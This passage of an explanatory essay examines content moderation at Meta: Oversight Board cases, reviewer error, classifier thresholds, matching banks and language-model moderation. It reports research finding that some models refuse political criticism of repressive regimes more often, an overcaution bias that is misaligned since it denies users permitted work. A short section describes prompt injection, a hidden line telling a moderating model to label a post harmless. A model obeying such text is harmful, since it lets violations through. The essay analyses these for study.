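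On a dashboard, the worse rule might look better, because none of the 700 wrongful removals departs from the company's own instructions.

The Board concluded that the ban restricted expression disproportionately and recommended ending it. It also had to find an alternative that reviewers could operate. Under one of Meta's options, a reviewer would first have to establish that a post fell under an exception, such as news reporting, and only then look for signs of violence. Meta said this would need much more human review and produce substantially more errors. The Board preferred an option that starts with the signs of violence, and added the exceptions at the end. As an instruction to a reviewer, its recommendation comes to roughly this:

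1. Check whether the post calls a listed person "shaheed".
2. If it does, look for anything else that breaks the policy, such as celebrating the person's violence as an achievement.
3. Look for a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list.
4. If neither search finds anything, leave the post up.
5. If either does, remove the post unless it reports on, neutrally discusses or condemns the person.

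A reviewer can check for a weapon at a glance, but the last step needs judgment, and the Board admitted that this step makes the rule harder to apply at scale. Meta had proposed six signs of violence. The Board rejected military language and the destruction of property as too broad, and dropped calls for violence because another policy already forbids them.

Neither side had good data. The Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts using "shaheed" after the attacks of 7 October 2023, which found only two that supported Hamas. But it covered only posts that Meta had left up, and nearly all of those described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any listed person or group, so the ban didn't apply to them. The study is therefore good evidence of how people use the word but not of what Meta had been removing. On the other side, no research showed that the word causes violence,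 although individual cases link violent acts to a desire for martyrdom.

A minority of the Board disagreed with the recommendation. Some of them thought terrorists' use of the word to glorify killers justified a ban. Others thought that, with so little data on either harm or wrongful removals, Meta should err towards safety. The majority answered that the damage to speech was tangible and that Meta's other rules would still prohibit glorification. More data would have narrowed the disagreement but not ended it, because the decision also depends on a judgment about which errors are worse.

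Meta tested the central recommendation before accepting it. In May 2024 it promised to assess what would stay up if reviewers used three signs of violence instead of six. Policy and enforcement staff tried the new guidance on real posts from countries where people often use the word. On 2 July the company committed to full implementation, saying that the Board's version caught the most potentially harmful content without disproportionately affecting speech, but it gave no figures. It also declined to publish its classifiers' accuracy by language or region, which would have helped outsiders judge whether Arabic speakers were still losing more legitimate posts than others.

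Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, criticizes the Board for tracking whether Meta carries out its recommendations but not whether users are better off as a result. The Board went a little further in this case, reporting in its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that daily posts containing "shaheed" with more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% after Meta had implemented most of the recommendations. A rise would be expected if the ban had been suppressing ordinary speech, but the figure doesn't separate mourning and news from praise, and events in the Middle East could also have contributed to it.

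Precise rules can also miss threats. The Oversight Board has warned that reviewers overlook veiled threats, which rely on coded phrases that only local people understand. Meta has begun to reconsider its rule on "calls for death" in non-threatening contexts such as banter and music, so an exception may eventually cover the cook's message to Marc.

### What reviewers add

Reviewers decide the cases that software sends them. Meta orders their queue by how severe a possible violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. It also deliberately sends reviewers posts that its classifiers handle badly. Reviewers therefore see unusually difficult posts, so their error rate can't be compared directly with a classifier's error rate on all posts.

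When reviewers find a violation, they also mark which policy the post broke, and Meta uses these labels to train classifiers, reassess their accuracy and improve its lists of known violating material. A reviewer's mistake can therefore affect decisions about many other posts. In the Öcalan case, the Board recommended that Facebook remove from its training data any past errors that resulted from the missing exception. This was sensible but may have been difficult, because a company that can't work out how many posts it wrongly removed will presumably struggle to identify which labels to discard.

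There is little public evidence on how long reviewers spend on each post. Blackwell's workshop study describes reviewers handling hundreds of items a day and spending seconds on each. Even at 400 items in an eight-hour shift, a reviewer who took no breaks would have an average of 72 seconds to read each post, recall the policy and enter a decision. That may be plenty of time for obvious spam, but it isn't long for finding out that a road has "shaheed" in its name.

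Evidence on whether reviewers agree with one another is even harder to find. Meta's quality assurance staff audit reviewers' decisions, and its Global Operations team adds further checks. Meta also recently began to measure accuracy for separate types of violation within the dangerous organisations policy, which addresses one of the gaps that the Öcalan case exposed. But its reply on "shaheed" gives no figures for how often two reviewers reach the same decision or how often auditors disagree with reviewers.

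Such a figure would need careful reading anyway. If two reviewers each removed a random 10% of posts without looking at them, they would still agree 82% of the time, mostly because both left the same posts up. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, observed agreement of 91% would give a kappa of 0.5, halfway between guesswork and perfect agreement.

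Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Both reviewers of the Öcalan post wrongly removed it. In another case, three moderators reviewed a video of men in Nigeria who had been beaten for allegedly being gay. The video showed the men's faces and broke four of Meta's policies, but it stayed up until the case reached the Oversight Board.

Poor language skills are one likely cause of shared mistakes. Meta commissioned the advisory body Business for Social Responsibility to examine its moderation during the May 2021 conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to the Oversight Board's summary, the report indicated that moderation had harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, largely because Meta lacked people with the right language skills and gave moderators poor guidance. Limited language skills had also led Meta to miss antisemitic posts. Meta said it would hire more moderators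 who understood the relevant dialects.

### Specialists and protected accounts

Platforms can recover some of the lost context by reserving difficult decisions for specialists, such as whether a photo of a listed man holding a rifle comes from a recruiter or a newspaper. Meta has historically done this, and told the Board that it hadn't given "context-specific decisions" to larger groups of reviewers because quality and consistency suffered.

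Specialists are scarce, so a company has to decide whose posts they review. Meta did this largely through a programme called cross-check, which gave some posts extra review before the company removed them. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) says the programme was meant to prevent over-enforcement. That was a reasonable aim for a company making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day, a figure the Oversight Board gave in a statement reprinted by TipRanks.

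For years the programme worked mainly from lists. If software or a user flagged a post from a listed account, the post went into a separate queue for reviewers to check before anyone acted on it. In 2021 Meta divided the programme in two. Early Response Secondary Review kept the lists, while General Secondary Review used ranking software that could pick out posts from any account, partly by estimating how likely a removal was to be a mistake.

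The public learned how large Meta's cross-check programme was from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that the programme had exempted high-profile users from some or all of the rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program*. The disclosures showed that it covered millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

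Those views came largely from delay. A post from a listed user stayed up while it waited for extra review, often for days, and it could stay up for weeks or months when queues backed up. Most posts attract attention early, so a long wait can amount to an exemption. If a post gets 90% of its views in the first two days and Meta removes it on the fifth, the removal prevents less than a tenth of the views. The Oversight Board was especially worried about material like revenge porn and credible threats, which does most of its damage while spreading fastest.

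Users on the list also got better judgment. If a politician on the list had posted the knife photo and the caption about Marc, specialists could have considered the context and seen a joke, whereas the cook's post went to a contractor who counted elements. The Board objected partly because Meta had given its best protection against mistakes to powerful people, chosen by criteria that nobody outside the company could check. Meta admitted to the Board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement.

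The Board's opinion of December 2022 made 32 recommendations, and Meta then changed how it builds, audits and monitors the lists and cleared backlogs. According to Meta's own data, resolution time fell by 96% for 90% of the review tasks created in the first half of 2023, compared with the second half of 2022. If the figure leaves out the slowest 10% of tasks, it may leave out the cases that worried the Board most.

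Meta kept control over who gets the protection. It agreed to separate, where possible, accounts listed for business reasons from those listed for human rights reasons. It refused to publish all the detailed criteria or let users apply for a place on the list, arguing that bad actors would exploit both. At the time of its reply, the Legal and Partnerships teams decided who qualified for three of the six categories.

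### Influence from company leaders and lobbyists

Cross-check also let senior staff intervene in individual cases. In its call for public comments, the Oversight Board explained that review of a post could go up to the company's leadership, depending on the case's complexity. Riley (2022), in a submission to the Board, argued that the programme let Meta use machines to enforce its rules as widely as possible and then reverse removals that would harm the company.

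Escalation can be appropriate, since few people would want a contractor to decide in 72 seconds whether to remove a head of state's post. The worry is what motivates the senior people who decide instead. A public policy employee who needs a government's goodwill has a motive to leave its minister's post alone, and the programme included such employees among the people reviewers consulted.

The Board asked Meta to keep business considerations out of decisions with human rights implications, and to make sure the team in charge didn't report to public policy or government relations staff. This resembles the separation of functions that Douek proposed. Meta agreed only in part. It replied that Public Policy is one of many teams it consults, that the team's knowledge of local conditions is valuable, and that "no one team's interests or views determine the outcome" of any moderation decision. It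 added that Global Operations, which runs the lists, reports through a separate line from Public Policy.

Meta's reply doesn't rule out a lot of influence, since a team can sway a decision without determining it. Meta also acknowledged that all its teams ultimately answer to the same leadership, and that economic considerations will inevitably play some part. Douek cited press reports that lobbyists and growth teams had interfered in enforcement at Facebook. The exchange with the Board shows that lobbying staff had a regular channel into these decisions, which makes the reports easier to believe, but it doesn't identify a post that stayed up because a lobbyist asked. An outsider would have trouble finding one, because a removal called off for business reasons looks the same to them as one called off to correct a mistake.

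## Classifiers, thresholds and matching banks

Most posts never reach a contractor or a specialist. Policy staff can influence what happens to these posts only through the examples that train the classifier, the thresholds that turn its scores into actions, and the stores of images and videos that the platform has already judged.

### From a written rule to a score

To build a classifier for threats, a platform first needs labelled examples. Staff collect, say, 200,000 posts, and people mark each one as breaking the rule or not. At Meta, some of these labels come from reviewers' ordinary decisions. The classifier is a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Training software runs each post through it, compares its score with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the difference. This continues until the scores stop improving on labelled posts that staff have held back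 for checking. The finished classifier can give any new post a score between 0 and 1.

This classifier doesn't contain the text of the rule. If policy staff exempt jokes between friends, it will keep scoring jokes as before until someone labels new examples and retrains it. Language models that read the policy itself work differently. Any fault in the internal guidance also reaches the classifier through the labels. If reviewers marked posts like the cook's as threats, the classifier will give similar posts high scores.

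Staff then attach actions to ranges of scores. The invented platform that handled the cook's post removes posts with scores of 0.95 or higher and sends those with scores from 0.70 up to 0.95 to human review. A platform can also demote a post, which means leaving it up but showing it to fewer people.

### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 80% of the posts that score 0.8 really do break the rule. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, C_FP the cost of a wrongful removal and C_FN the cost of a missed violation. Correct decisions cost nothing. Removing the post then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Removal is at least as good as leaving the post up when

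p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. By the same formula, a platform with no reviewers and a threshold of 0.95 is treating a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a missed violation.

Having human reviewers changes when software should remove a post automatically. Suppose a missed violation counts as a loss of 1, a wrongful removal as 4, and a review as 0.2, and assume, optimistically, that reviewers are always right. If p is the probability that a post violates the policy, review has a lower expected loss than leaving the post up when p is above 0.2, and a lower expected loss than removing it when p is below 0.95. So a threshold of 0.95 for automatic removal can also suit a platform that thinks wrongful removals are only four times as bad as missed violations, provided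 it has enough reviewers. If reviews become twice as expensive, at 0.4, automatic removal should start at 0.9, and posts that score below 0.4 should not be reviewed. The company's budget for reviewers therefore affects which posts its software removes automatically, even when the content policy stays the same.

Demotion can be useful where reviewers are scarce. If demoting a post prevents 70% of the harm of a violation and does 30% of the damage of a wrongful removal, it has the lowest expected harm of the available options for scores between about 0.63 and 0.90. The cook's post scored 0.83, so a platform without reviewers would have demoted it, or removed it if demotion wasn't available.

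The formula gives a bad threshold if its inputs are wrong. One pair of costs can't fit both a threat with ten views and one with a million. A classifier can also be well calibrated across the whole platform but poorly calibrated for one language. The platform still has to set a threshold, and if the policy team leaves that to engineers, the engineers decide part of the policy.

### When violations are rare

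Even a very good classifier can be wrong in about half of the cases where it acts, because most posts break no rule. In another invented example, a platform checks one billion posts, of which one million (0.1%) break a rule. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the platform acts on. The table shows the results of two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
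| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Correct removals | 900,000 | 700,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 999,000 | 99,900 |
| Precision | about 47% | about 88% |
| Missed violations | 100,000 | 300,000 |

At the lower threshold, the classifier wrongly removes one in every thousand harmless posts. Because there are 999 million harmless posts, it removes more harmless posts than real violations. Raising the threshold avoids 899,100 wrongful removals but misses 200,000 more violations. That is an improvement unless a missed violation is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a wrongful removal, which it may well be for some threats.

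The same arithmetic makes classifiers look more precise in laboratory tests than they are in use. On a test set in which half the posts break the rule, the classifier with the lower threshold would have a precision of 99.9%.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, avoided this problem by testing classifiers on something close to ordinary traffic. They drew random samples in eight languages and four countries from all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each of the 540,000 sampled tweets. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful under Twitter's own policy. They ran widely used public classifiers, including Google's Perspective API, on the random samples, and no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. The most common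 false alarms were crude or aggressive tweets that didn't attack a protected group. These made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hateful language without endorsing it.

The scores were still useful for deciding which tweets people should review first. About half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. In a batch of 100,000 tweets with average prevalence, that means roughly 145 hateful tweets among 3,200. That is far too few to justify removing all 3,200, but a reviewer would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they picked tweets at random.

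Tonneau and colleagues simulated this arrangement, with reviewers starting from the tweets that scored highest on predicted hate and early engagement. At the staffing levels the company reported, reviewers prevented on average only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. They conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend money, not because of technical limits. Their figures support this conclusion for human review but not for automatic removal, which worked badly at every threshold. However, they tested public models, and a platform's own classifiers may do better because they can use more information about the account and its history.

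### An exception the classifier ignored

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture with a Portuguese title about the signs of breast cancer and eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Facebook's written policy on nudity explicitly allowed this for "breast cancer awareness". Software removed the post anyway, according to the Oversight Board's 2021 decision *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*.

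Facebook had trained the classifier to find nudity in photos, and the post did contain nudity. The exception depended on the post's purpose, which the words on the picture made clear, but the system didn't detect "breast cancer" in Portuguese. The classifier's score was closer to the probability of nudity than to the probability of a violation, which the cost formula needs. A higher threshold might not have helped, since a nudity classifier can give a photo like this a very high score even when the post is allowed.

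Average accuracy can hide this kind of fault. If one nude photo in a thousand falls under the exception, a classifier that ignores the exception loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on nude photos. In the Öcalan case, Facebook had lost an exception it had written for its reviewers. The nudity exception was in the public policy all along, but it had no effect on the software's decision.

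The user appealed, but Facebook noticed the mistake only after the Oversight Board took the case. It restored the post in early December, more than a month after the awareness campaign had ended. Facebook also argued that it didn't matter to the case whether software or a person had removed the post. That may be true for one user, but a classifier will go on removing similar pictures until someone changes it, while a reviewer who overlooks the exception once may remember it the next time. The Oversight Board asked Facebook to improve its detection of text on images, to let users appeal to a person, and to keep checking a representative sample of automated removals.

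In July 2021 the company improved its detection of text about breast cancer. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, over 30 days in early 2023 the change sent 2,500 posts to human review that the software would previously have removed. The figure doesn't show how many of those posts stayed up, but it suggests that the Brazilian user's experience was common. The Oversight Board returned to these recommendations in a later case about breast self-examination.

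### One mistake, many copies

A matching bank stores images and videos that a reviewer has already judged, so that a platform can act on copies automatically without estimating anything. As with PhotoDNA, software recognises the copies by a numerical signature called a hash. Meta can set a bank to delete matches, put a warning screen over them or leave them alone. A bank can check new uploads only or search old posts as well.

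Matching banks let a platform apply one careful decision thousands of times, and reviewers don't have to keep looking at the same horrifying picture. But a hash identifies the image, not the user's reason for posting it, so a bank set to delete will remove a campaigner's post condemning what the image shows as well as a supporter's post praising it. A wrong entry is also much worse than a wrong classifier score, because it affects every copy of the image.

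The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a wrong entry in a matching bank. In September 2020, during protests after a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. The cartoon broke no rule, but a reviewer mistakenly put it into a bank for criminal organisations. Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image went into that bank, so the safeguard evidently didn't work. Two reviewers who each made mistakes independently 2% of the time would both be wrong about only one image in 2,500. Reviewers who share guidance and gaps in local knowledge will make the same mistake more often.

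In January 2022, sixteen months after the user posted the cartoon, the bank matched it and Meta removed it. Only three people had seen it, and nobody had reported it. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal, this time under its policy on violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

The bank had also removed other users' copies. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals, or 98%. The user in this case was presumably among the five who lost. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it continued to match more copies. Douek's claim that correcting a single error leaves its cause in place is right here.

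But Meta did have an alert for banked items with many successful appeals. It went off around the time of the user's removal and was sent to an engineering team. A month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case, nobody had reviewed or removed the entry, and the Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for doing so. This fits Klonick's point that single decisions can inform the rest of the system, although here nobody with the power to remove the entry acted on the information.

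After the Board took the case, Meta reversed the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts. Meta told the Board how many copies it had removed using the bank but didn't let the Board publish the number, so outsiders can't work out what share of users appealed. CDT (2022), an American digital rights group, had complained in a comment on the case that Meta published little about its banks. Outsiders could not tell whether the bank included images from the database that companies share to fight terrorism.

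Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a banked item after a small number of successful appeals so that staff can review it again. Some Meta teams already had one, and others were expected to adopt it. Harmless items go into an "ignore" bank, which protects them from future removal. For some established banks, staff identify items with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta did not adopt a single deadline for all banks, and it refused to publish error rates for wrongly banked items, arguing that the figures could confuse people without more context.

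A circuit breaker would very probably have caught the error with the cartoon, which drew 210 successful appeals. It will do less for an image when the people who posted it don't appeal, perhaps because they have forgotten an old post that few people saw. To find those errors, someone has to re-check a sample of the bank.

### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Some automatic decisions are determined by details that no one at the platform chose. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) repeated the final stage of training 40 times for the best public model they could find for detecting toxic text. They used the same examples and method each time and changed only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such as the order of the training examples. They discarded five versions that performed worse than the original and ran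 the other 35 on four sets of test posts.

At least two of the 35 versions disagreed on 34.2% of the posts. Adding versions can only raise that figure, so the average disagreement between two versions, 8.3%, is a better guide to what happens when a platform replaces one version with another. The team repeated the experiment with a second model, keeping 16 of 20 versions, and the corresponding figures were 23.9% and 6.9%.

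Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin, and argue that it violates freedom of expression and fair procedure. But the odds were far from even. On posts where any versions disagreed, the split averaged about 86% to 14%. The test posts were also chosen for difficulty, and the original model got only 58% to 83% right, depending on the set. On ordinary traffic, where most posts are plainly harmless, there would surely be much less disagreement. Difficulty doesn't explain all the disagreement, though, because the versions sometimes disagreed about posts on which every human annotator had agreed.

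These results are a problem for anyone who judges moderation only by its overall pattern of errors. The 35 versions make about the same number of mistakes, so that standard gives a platform little reason to prefer one over another. But the choice determines whether some people's posts stay up or come down, and no one at the platform can give those people a reason for the difference. The explanation for a decision may also change with the version. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on the subject, reports that equally good models often differ in which features of a case led to the result.

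A platform could reduce the problem by training several versions of its classifier and sending a post to a reviewer when the versions disagree. It may not need many. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found, in experiments on employment data, that a small but varied set of models gave a good estimate of how many predictions were arbitrary. No one seems to have shown that the same holds for moderation.

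Newer research has compared different moderation products, whose disagreements are less random. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems and found systematic differences in where they drew the line for hate speech across 125 groups of people. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated sentences containing a slur as harmful even when they praised the group, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. The supplier made these choices, deliberately or not, and a platform that buys such a system gets the supplier's policy on reclaimed slurs, whatever the platform's own rules say.

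### Who gets the errors

Errors also affect some groups more than others. In experiments by Gomez and colleagues, versions of the first model disagreed on about 35% of posts attacking LGBTQ people and 30% of posts attacking women or men. Versions of the second model disagreed more than twice as often on racist posts as on sexist ones.

Some of the unevenness starts with the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research on African American English, including a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues. They found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect. So part of the error came from annotators who misread the tweets, and the classifiers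 learned it from their labels.

Single words can have the same effect. HateCheck, a set of test sentences published in 2021, includes harmless sentences in which people use a slur about their own group. Four systems classified only about 18% to 40% of these correctly, although they classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Their training data presumably included plenty of friendly swearing and far fewer slurs used this way.

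The gaps between languages are large. Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks hateful tweets above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the prevalence of hateful tweets, roughly 0.003 in their data. The best classifier for each language scored 0.31 in French, 0.28 in Spanish, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. The exact order is uncertain because hate was rarer in some languages, which lowers the score even for an equally good classifier, and because the random samples contained as few as 30 hateful tweets in a language. English's poor result still suggests that more training data isn't enough.

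These differences affect how many reviewers a platform needs. In the simulation, around 1,000 moderators could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. Reported staffing didn't match these needs, leaving Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated".

Sabadin and colleagues ran a more controlled test of five public systems, from a simple keyword list to two recent multilingual models, in eleven languages. They measured how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones that looked similar, and compared the results with the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same sentences. The system was reliably worse than the native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin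 alphabet, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

Two of the three authors work for a company that sells moderation technology, and they would like systems to look for harmful behaviour instead of harmful words. They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether that would work better, but their measurements of existing systems don't depend on the answer.

Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier that is close to guesswork in Arabic, because at any setting it removes ordinary posts at nearly the same rate as hateful ones. A platform that reports only wrongful removals can make the language it serves worst look like the one it serves best. For example, a keyword list with no Turkish words would wrongly remove no Turkish posts, but it would also miss every Turkish threat.

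## Language models that apply the written policy directly

A large language model can apply a content policy without first learning it from thousands of labelled posts. The model can follow instructions written in ordinary sentences, so staff can give it the policy and a post and ask whether the post breaks the rules. OpenAI proposed in 2023 that platforms use its model GPT-4 this way. The method is now called policy-as-prompt because the policy becomes part of the prompt, the text that a model receives as its instructions.

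In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. A developer supplies a written policy, and the model reasons over it and returns a label for the post with an explanation (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, 2026). *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a smaller model of the same kind that also handles images and several languages. In its reasoning mode, it writes a short chain of reasoning that applies the policy and cites the categories the post violates, then gives its verdict.

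### What an edit to the policy changes

Suppose policy staff want to protect posts like the cook's, so they add a sentence to the rule on threats: "Leave up obvious jokes between friends, even if they show a weapon." A trained classifier would have to be retrained on newly labelled examples before it could apply the change, and staff would have to check that it hadn't become worse at something else. A model that receives the policy as a prompt can apply the new sentence to the next post.

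| | Trained classifier | Model that receives the policy |
|---|---|---|
| How staff add an exception | Relabel examples and retrain | Add a sentence to the prompt |
| Earliest effect | After retraining | The next post |
| Output | A score | A label, often with an explanation |
| How staff trade one kind of error for the other | Move the threshold | Reword the policy, or ask for a score and set a threshold |
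| What the written rule doesn't reveal | Which features of a post produce the score | How the model interprets the words, what else is in the prompt, and how its developer trained it |

Staff would be unwise to change the policy wording as fast as the model allows, because a careless edit affects every post at once and a model may not flag an odd instruction as a contractor might. Neumann and colleagues point out that writing, evaluating and trying out a new prompt also takes time. A careful team would keep a few hundred posts labelled by its own policy staff, run the model on them with the old and new wording, and read every case where the model and the staff disagreed. Some disagreements would be misreadings by the model, and others would show that the policy was ambiguous.

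Language models would make some of the failures in earlier cases easier to repair. A model couldn't have applied Facebook's lost exception for posts about Abdullah Öcalan's prison conditions either, but once staff had found it, they could have added it to the prompt and rerun old removals to see which decisions changed. If Facebook had kept the posts, it could have used the results to estimate how many it had wrongly removed, which it told the Oversight Board it couldn't do.

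Facebook's software detected the nudity in the Brazilian breast cancer post but not the Portuguese words that made it permissible. A model that can read text in images and is given the written exception at least has the information it needs to connect those words to the exception.

### What the prompt doesn't settle

Neumann and colleagues argue that supplying rules as a prompt does not fully govern a model, partly because the platform's policy is only one of several sets of instructions. The model's developer can set its own instructions, which take priority over those of the businesses that use the model, and the businesses' instructions take priority over those of ordinary users. The paper calls this arrangement a prompt stack. A platform's policy team can't see the layers above its own, so it may think it is writing a hard rule when those layers can override it.

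The model reads both the policy and the post as text, so a user can hide an instruction in the post, such as a line in tiny print telling the model to label it harmless. Engineers call this prompt injection. A contractor who noticed such a line would probably look harder at the post.

Even without any tampering, the model has to interpret the policy. If a rule forbids "credible" threats without defining the word, the model's training largely determines which threats count as credible. Neumann and colleagues quote a 2025 paper on policy-as-prompt by Konstantina Palla and colleagues: "Writing for machines relies on machine interpretation". Policy specialists used to explain a rule to moderators, who could discuss it with them and report problems. In policy-as-prompt, all that nuance has to be written into a single text for a machine.

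Training can also give a model leanings that no policy writer chose. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026) summarises research in which popular models refused requests for political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as similar requests about more democratic ones. The research covered what models will write, and a model that avoids writing such criticism may still moderate it fairly. A platform would have to test whether its model does, because a bias that came from training would not appear in the written policy.

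The model's explanation of a verdict helps staff find misreadings. If a joke is flagged because it "specifies a time, a method and a target", staff can see that the model checked for those elements and ignored the humor. But a plausible explanation doesn't prove what produced the verdict, and staff who read only the explanations may overlook an influence that the explanations omit.

Neumann and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and they hold prompts to a high standard, which is absolute control over a model. Prompts can't meet that standard, but internal guidance for reviewers never met it either. A platform choosing between models and reviewers needs to know which make fewer and less harmful mistakes, and the paper gives no error rates.

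They also argue that a language model should only assist human decisions, because it can't take responsibility for its own. The tracing condition doesn't require this restriction, since a head of policy could meet the condition. But she would have to know how the model interprets her written policy, and if another company built the model, much of the relevant information is unavailable to her.

Neumann and colleagues recommend sensitivity analyses, which measure how much a model's decisions change when the prompt does. In an invented example, staff replace "credible threat" with "serious threat", thinking the two mean the same, and rerun 10,000 representative posts. The model now removes 60 posts it had kept and keeps 60 it had removed. The number of removals stays the same, so a report of totals would not show the change. On a platform that makes a million such decisions a day, the new wording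 would change about 12,000 of them.

### Tests of different models

*BELLS-O* (2026) independently tested gpt-oss-safeguard and a range of other models on harmful material from AI systems, with 100 harmful examples in each of eleven categories. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard detected between 71.2% and 98.6% of the examples, depending on the category. OpenAI's general model of the same size did worse in at least seven categories, by up to 47 percentage points. A larger general model from the same family, gpt-oss-120b, did better than the small safeguard model in all eleven, although some of those gaps are too small to be meaningful with 100 examples per category.

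The results measure only recall, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. AI output also differs from what people post to their friends, so the figures can't be applied to a social network.

The test results are evidence of how much the choice of model matters. In one category, gpt-oss-120b detected 93.4% of the harmful examples, while another OpenAI model, gpt-5.2, detected 66.6%. The same model could also give different results on the same examples. In another category, gpt-oss-120b averaged 74.6% over five runs. Each run used 100 examples and so produced a whole-number percentage, which means the runs must have differed to give that average. Two specialised safety models had whole-number averages in every category, which is what identical runs would produce.

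Specialised training doesn't necessarily help a model follow a particular platform's rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. One was Llama Guard, which Meta trained on its own list of harms. The researchers ran it once with that list and once with Bluesky's full policy. They also tested Shieldstral, whose developers trained it to accept different policies, and compared it with the general model it came from. Neither specialised model did better than general-purpose models. Llama Guard was not flexible enough to adapt to another policy, and Shieldstral caught a high share of violating posts but flagged too many harmless ones.

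A likely explanation is that a model trained to recognise harm learns a broad idea of harm and keeps applying it even when a platform's policy is more permissive. If so, a team that loosens a rule may find that the model's decisions change less than it intended.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) provides a set of images for testing models under changing policies. It derives the correct labels from explicit rules and votes on each image's attributes, so testers can check whether a model's verdict changes when the rule does. The paper warns that developers could tune a model to the policies in its catalogue, which would make the model look more adaptable than it is. It also warns against making a model the sole authority on safety without human review.

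### Meta's shift away from contractors

Meta was already using language models for some enforcement in 2025. That spring, the company wrote that the models were beginning to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. TechRound, citing Meta's integrity report for early 2025, wrote that the models also took posts out of review queues when they were highly confident the posts were harmless.

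On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use "more advanced AI systems" across its apps and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models. The AI would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

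People would still write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, and make the most complex and consequential decisions. Meta's examples were appeals against account disablement and reports to law enforcement. People would therefore still decide those cases individually, but would direct much of the contractors' routine work through policy. The published Community Standards would stay the same.

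Meta supported the plan with results from its own early tests. It said that AI caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation content as its review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. It also said that one system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. Meta published these figures without the test sets or error counts.

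The 60% is hard to interpret because Meta didn't define the rate. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake, and AI then finds 1,800 violations where the reviewers found 900. If Meta meant the share of removals that are mistakes, that share would fall from 10% to 4%, and the AI would make 75 wrongful removals, compared with the reviewers' 100. If Meta meant the share of harmless posts that are removed, wrongful removals would fall to 40. Both would be improvements, but the first would leave almost twice as many people wrongly accused of soliciting sex.

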